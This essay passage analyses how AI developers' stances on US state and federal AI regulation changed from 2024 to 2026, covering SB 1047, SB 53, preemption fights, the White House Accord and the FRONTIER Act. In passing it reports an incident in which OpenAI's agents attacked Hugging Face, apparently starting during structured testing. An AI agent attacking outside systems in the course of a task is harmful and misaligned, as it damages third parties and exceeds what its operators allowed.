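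Meta's refusal is the best evidence that opposition had not moved on from the law itself, because Kaplan rejected Europe's whole direction a year after the Act became law. It shows that a company can keep objecting to a law's direction long after it can no longer prevent the law. But the code was voluntary, and Meta was free to refuse it. Pressure to sign, backed by the prospect of stricter checks, threatened that freedom and could have provoked reactance even though the underlying law was settled. The refusal would be stronger evidence if Meta had also defied the Act or challenged the 10^25 presumption in court.

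## How company positions on American laws changed from 2024 to 2026

In the United States, companies have argued mostly about pending bills, whereas in Europe they were arguing about a law that had already passed. OpenAI in particular has changed what it asks for. In August 2024, it told California to leave the regulation of frontier models to the federal government. In early 2025, it asked the federal government for a "purely voluntary" framework. By September 2026, it supported mandatory outside audits.

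A company that opposes a bill may object to any binding rule, to that bill's trigger or duties, or to a state writing the rule. The last objection is the hardest to interpret, because a company may sincerely prefer one national rule or may prefer Congress because Congress seldom acts. California State Senator Scott Wiener suspected the second motive. In an interview quoted in Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, he said that the companies telling states to defer to Congress were often the ones blocking bills there.

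### The letters on Senate Bill 1047

Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have required much more of developers than the state laws that followed it. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and, from 2026, required annual outside audits of compliance. It used compute only to determine which models it covered. But the ban on risky releases was close to an action trigger. The developer would have judged the risk first, and a court might have judged it again later.

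Anthropic objected to the duties the bill would impose. In a July 2024 letter, it offered to support the bill if legislators made several changes. It wanted the state to punish companies for harm that had occurred instead of policing their precautions in advance, and to drop a proposed new agency. Legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. On August 21, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain.

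OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should handle the national security risks of frontier models and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill.

Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters objecting to the bill. Meta worried that developers of models like Llama, which anyone can download and modify, might be held responsible for what other people did with them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar argument on behalf of start-ups. But according to Obsolete, Microsoft never formally opposed the bill, though it said it would prefer a national law, and Elon Musk supported the bill.

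### The attempt to stop state laws in 2025

After Newsom vetoed the bill, much of the industry turned from fighting individual state bills to asking Congress to override them. The Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. According to Obsolete's comparison of the replies, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz asked for federal law to override state AI laws. Google wanted a unified national framework for frontier models instead, while OpenAI wanted a voluntary one. The trade group TechNet suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Amazon complained about a growing patchwork of state rules but did not explicitly ask for preemption, and neither Microsoft nor Anthropic mentioned it.

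Republicans in Congress then went further than most of these requests by putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, with no federal rules to replace the state ones. The House passed the bill by a single vote in May 2025. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband funding, so a state taking the money would have to suspend its AI laws.

Amodei opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He argued that, without a federal plan, it would prevent states from acting and leave the country with no national policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that some regulation was still needed but that a patchwork of state laws "would probably be a real mess". American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta has backed with tens of millions of dollars, bought advertisements supporting the moratorium. Microsoft had stayed out of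 the fight over Senate Bill 1047, but a lobbyist it shared with Amazon, Google and Meta pushed for the moratorium, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Obsolete.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The campaign against state AI laws continued through the executive branch. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), President Trump signed an order that December creating a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides some of these laws. Neither measure is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that the president and the commission lack the power to preempt state law.

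A trade group's position doesn't reliably show what its members think. TechNet's members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, but Anthropic's chief executive attacked the kind of moratorium the group had proposed. An unnamed lobbyist told Obsolete that the larger companies all wanted a blanket ban but had avoided asking for it themselves because they feared it would look greedy. The lobbyist exaggerated in saying that all of them wanted it, since Anthropic opposed it publicly.

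### Narrower bills and friendlier companies

While Congress debated the moratorium, California was writing Senate Bill 53, which dropped the earlier bill's ban on risky releases and most of its other duties. In August 2025 Chris Lehane of OpenAI wrote to Newsom, asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government's AI testers. Lehane was objecting to extra state requirements, but he accepted that developers might have duties.

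Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025. It still preferred federal legislation but said AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. It considered the threshold of 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point, though one that might miss some powerful models. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step towards balanced regulation. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz praised some provisions for start-ups but complained that the law regulated how companies develop AI.

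New York's RAISE Act drew harsher criticism. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called it a stupid state bill that would hurt the United States. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that it was too broad and might burden smaller companies. In December, when the governor signed the act with an agreement to amend it, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it but repeated that they wanted a federal law. By 2026 both companies were testifying in favour of Illinois's Senate Bill 315, including its yearly audits.

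| Date | Measure | Company or group | Position | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to August 2024 | SB 1047 | Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support | Enforcement before any harm |
| Summer 2024 | SB 1047 | Google and Meta | Against | The duties; for Meta, the effect on downloadable models |
| Summer 2024 | SB 1047 | Andreessen Horowitz | Against | The burden on start-ups and open models |
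| August 2024 | SB 1047 | OpenAI | Against | State authority |
| Early 2025 | Federal override of state laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, TechNet | For | State authority; OpenAI also wanted federal rules to be voluntary |
| June 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Anthropic | Against | No federal standard to replace state laws |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act | Andreessen Horowitz partner | Against | State authority and harm to American AI |
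| August 2025 | SB 53 | OpenAI | Asked for other commitments to count as compliance | Duplicate rules |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | Anthropic | For | Makes existing practices compulsory |
| September 2025, after signing | SB 53 | Meta | Favourable | Balance |
| December 2025, at signing | RAISE Act | OpenAI and Anthropic | Favourable | A step towards national rules |
| 2026 | SB 315 | OpenAI and Anthropic | For | Testified for the bill and its audits |
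| 2026 | SB 315 | Chamber of Progress | Against | Audits that could expose sensitive systems |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | TechNet | Welcomed the discussion without endorsing the bill | Wants a national framework |
| September 2026 | Federal rules | OpenAI | For mandatory outside audits | A national standard |

Part of the change in this table comes from differences between the bills. A company that opposed Senate Bill 1047 and accepted Senate Bill 53 may not have changed its mind, because the second bill required much less. OpenAI's position changed most clearly. In 2024 it objected to a state regulating frontier models, and two years later it testified for a state law that regulates them and requires an audit. It also moved from supporting voluntary federal rules to supporting mandatory ones. There is much less evidence that Google and Meta changed their positions, and almost none that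 Andreessen Horowitz did.

### Why a company might want its own practice made law

A law that requires what a company already does costs it little and forces its rivals to catch up. Suppose a law requires safety work costing $20 million a year. A company that already spends $18 million would have to add $2 million, while a rival that spends $5 million would have to add $15 million. The law would also stop the rival from cutting back later to save money.

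Anthropic made this argument openly when it endorsed Senate Bill 53. It said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It argued that without a law, companies might weaken their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, whereas a compulsory rule would hold them all to the same obligations. The argument fits Anthropic's later decision to drop its general pledge to pause.

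Competitive advantage and safety are hard to separate here because the same rule serves both. A better test is whether a company supports duties that go beyond its current practice. Anthropic passed at least a mild version of this test in Massachusetts, where it praised a plan for independent risk reviews every 120 days. OpenAI opposed the plan.

### Promises in place of law

A company can also offer an earlier commitment as a reason not to pass a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett analysed this possibility in "Self-Regulation and Social Welfare" (2000), a study of companies that reduced pollution voluntarily. In their model, companies first decide how much to clean up. Citizens who want more then decide whether to organise and lobby, which is expensive. If the voluntary clean-up is good enough, the remaining gain from a law no longer justifies the expense.

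A simplified version shows how good the promise has to be. Let W be what a law is worth to its supporters, v what the voluntary promise is worth to them, p the chance that a campaign succeeds and c its cost. They campaign only if

p(W − v) > c,

so the smallest promise that stops them is worth

v = W − c/p.

Suppose a law is worth 100 to its supporters, campaigning for it costs them 20, and the campaign has a 40 percent chance of success. Companies can avoid the law with a promise worth 50 to the supporters, because a 40 percent chance of gaining the other 50 is worth only the 20 they would spend. If the chance of success rises to 80 percent, the promise must be worth 75. Companies therefore promise more when the threat of legislation is stronger. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this in data on toxic chemicals, which showed that emissions fell more in states with more members of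 conservation groups.

They also showed that this kind of bargain can leave both sides better off, because nobody has to pay for a political fight. But the companies in their model reduce pollution before the citizens decide, often by installing equipment that stays in place. A promise about AI safety is easier to withdraw. If supporters of a law thought there was only a 50 percent chance that the companies would keep their word, the promise in the example would have to offer as much as the whole law to be worth 50 to them.

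On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord, which relies on voluntary steps such as internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and that the accord did not rule out later regulation. The same day, Senator Cruz blocked a bill that would have required access to new models 45 days before their release.

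If each week of waiting cost a company $100 million, a 45-day wait would cost about $640 million, unless the company could use the time for testing it had already planned. For a company that already gave the government 30 days under Trump's voluntary order, the added cost would be about $210 million. Paying an auditor would cost much less, so a company would have good reason to prefer the accord.

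The timing does not show that the accord stopped legislation. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. The talks had already stalled by the early morning of September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The companies may have been negotiating the accord during those talks, so it could still have weakened the case for a bill, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Cruz's action was not a rejection of every rule either. In November, he said he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

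The accord also failed to satisfy those calling for binding rules. Thirteen days before the signing, twenty organisations had written to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wanted binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Under Maxwell and colleagues' model, these demands would have faded after the signing if the promise had been good enough, but they did not.

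OpenAI's conduct also suggests that not every pledge is meant as a substitute for law. On September 9, almost three weeks before its chief executive signed the accord, the company called for mandatory national safety rules, so it is very unlikely to have meant the accord to prevent all regulation. It might still have hoped to shape the rules, since it supported the Illinois audits but had opposed the deeper Massachusetts reviews only weeks before.

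### Preemption as the price of support

Most companies that accept federal rules want Congress to override state laws in return, and they want this more as more states legislate. Suppose a federal law would cost a company $30 million a year and each state law costs it $5 million. If three states have laws, the company pays $15 million and would rather have no federal law. If ten do, it pays $50 million and would save $20 million if a federal law replaced them all.

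If the federal law only sets a floor, stricter state laws stay in force. If four of the ten states kept stricter rules, the company would pay $30 million to comply with the federal law and $20 million to comply with the state laws, so it would save nothing. In practice, each additional state law costs less than $5 million to comply with when the laws are very similar, which weakens the companies' complaint about a patchwork. When Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for examples of state AI laws with contradictory requirements, they gave examples of different definitions but no contradictions.

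Trade groups have pressed hardest for federal preemption of state AI laws. TechNet welcomed the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026 as a way of "avoiding a patchwork of conflicting state regulation". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. In December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that preemption was not an objective "for its own sake" and that the aim was one harmonised national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

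The House changed its offer to the companies twice in 2026. The June draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, with the override expiring after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. In July, the FRONTIER Act replaced that part of the draft with an override that covers fewer subjects. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office gives the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of what the clause targets. The new override would have no expiry date, and ARI criticised it for permanently restricting the states.

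On November 19 Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, published an outline that would replace this ceiling with a minimum standard, leaving more protective state laws in force. Whether a state law is more protective could itself be disputed, since it may be stricter than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another. For example, the federal bill requires yearly audits of some developers whose revenue is too low for the Illinois audit requirement to apply. A state could also demand faster incident reports but impose smaller fines.

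Anthropic has tried to take a middle position. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, wrote in October that since 2024 the company had wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that the override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He also acknowledged that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any bill that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. Mowshowitz, who reproduced the statement, thought the company's draft bill lacked the strong standard that was supposed to justify the override. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak of the draft bill put Anthropic on the defensive.

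### Money in the midterm elections

Companies and their executives also tried to influence who would write the laws. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president donated to Leading the Future, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

Meta put $65 million into its own political effort. In an October post quoted by Mowshowitz, the reporter Teddy Schleifer wrote that Meta had withdrawn $25 million of it, about 40 percent. Schleifer called the withdrawal unusual, and Mowshowitz read it as a sign that political power was shifting towards supporters of regulation. That is plausible, but Meta could also have decided that the spending was achieving little, and it still left about $40 million in place. The withdrawal doesn't show that Meta changed its position on any trigger.

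By then, opposition to AI rules had become harder to defend politically. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Data centres raise issues such as electricity prices, so the figure overstates concern about catastrophic risk. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose bill the White House had called unfixable, won 69.5 percent of the vote against a sitting senator in a June state senate primary, according to Broadband Breakfast. One local race can't show that the bill helped him, but the bill evidently didn't prevent him from winning.

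### Where the federal bills stood in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, had hoped in September for a hearing in November and a House vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by December 1 Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Besides the floor, her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of work in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

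Other bills use different triggers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill measures training by cost instead of operations. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train, but systems offered to others must also have earned their operator at least $500 million the year before. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but as written it excludes incidents during structured testing, where that attack began. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a federal law that bars states from setting stricter rules.

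Stan reports that Senate negotiators in September discussed a legal duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws. On December 4, AP found no clear consensus on the contents of a final law and no agreement on overriding state laws. According to Keith, three panellists at a conference that week, including Schruers and Fiefia, doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Such a law would also need either Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

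### Four explanations for the change

A sense that rules were inevitable could explain only some of the companies' shift away from fighting them. It fits Meta's praise for Senate Bill 53 and OpenAI's for the RAISE Act, which came after governors had signed the bills, though the companies may have been polite to their new regulators without liking the laws any better. It does not explain OpenAI's testimony in Illinois or Anthropic's qualified support for Senate Bill 1047, which came while Newsom was still deciding whether to veto the bill. State laws were also far from inevitable in 2026, since a federal task force existed to challenge them and the White House had just helped to stop one in Utah. Andreessen Horowitz kept funding opposition even after two large states had enacted laws.

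Another explanation is that companies had already paid for compliance. By 2026 the leading developers had published safety frameworks and California's law was in force, so the reporting duties in Illinois added little. This explanation best fits Anthropic's endorsement of Senate Bill 53, because the company gave this reason itself. But OpenAI had a safety framework in December 2023 and still opposed Senate Bill 1047 eight months later. Google and Meta promised in Seoul in May 2024 to set their own risk thresholds, but they did not support the bill either. The explanation also doesn't show why OpenAI would back compulsory outside audits, which add to the cost of a company's own testing.

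The alternatives to legislation may also have started to look worse. After the government abruptly restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, executives who had expected Trump to leave the industry alone wanted a formal framework instead, according to the Politico report that Constantin summarises. The FRONTIER Act would provide one, under which the Commerce Department could suspend a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the department made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the department would have to justify the order. Rep. Trahan's office describes this as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

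That protection is incomplete. The June restrictions relied on export controls and a fear of foreign military use, so the government could argue that a similar future order had nothing to do with imminent catastrophic risk. The timing is a larger problem for the explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the RAISE Act in December 2025, just after Trump ordered the Justice Department to attack state AI laws, when the alternative to accepting state regulation looked better for the companies than it had for some time. The explanation also doesn't account for Anthropic's support for Senate Bill 53 three months earlier.

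Finally, the security incidents of 2026 may have changed companies' positions. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules less than two months after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic changed its draft bill in response to that summer's incidents. But the incidents can't explain anything that happened before July 2026, including the support for the California and New York laws and the June draft of the federal bill. And despite the incidents, OpenAI was still opposing the Massachusetts reviews in August.

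The effects of the incidents and the fear of arbitrary intervention are especially hard to separate, because both came in the few months before OpenAI's September statement. Companies' responses to Trahan's rewritten bill could help distinguish their motives. A company that wants federal law mainly to escape state rules should lose interest once stricter state laws can remain in force. If the incidents persuaded it that outside audits were necessary, it should keep supporting them even without preemption. A company that mostly fears another sudden suspension should care more about whether the bill keeps its limits on emergency orders.
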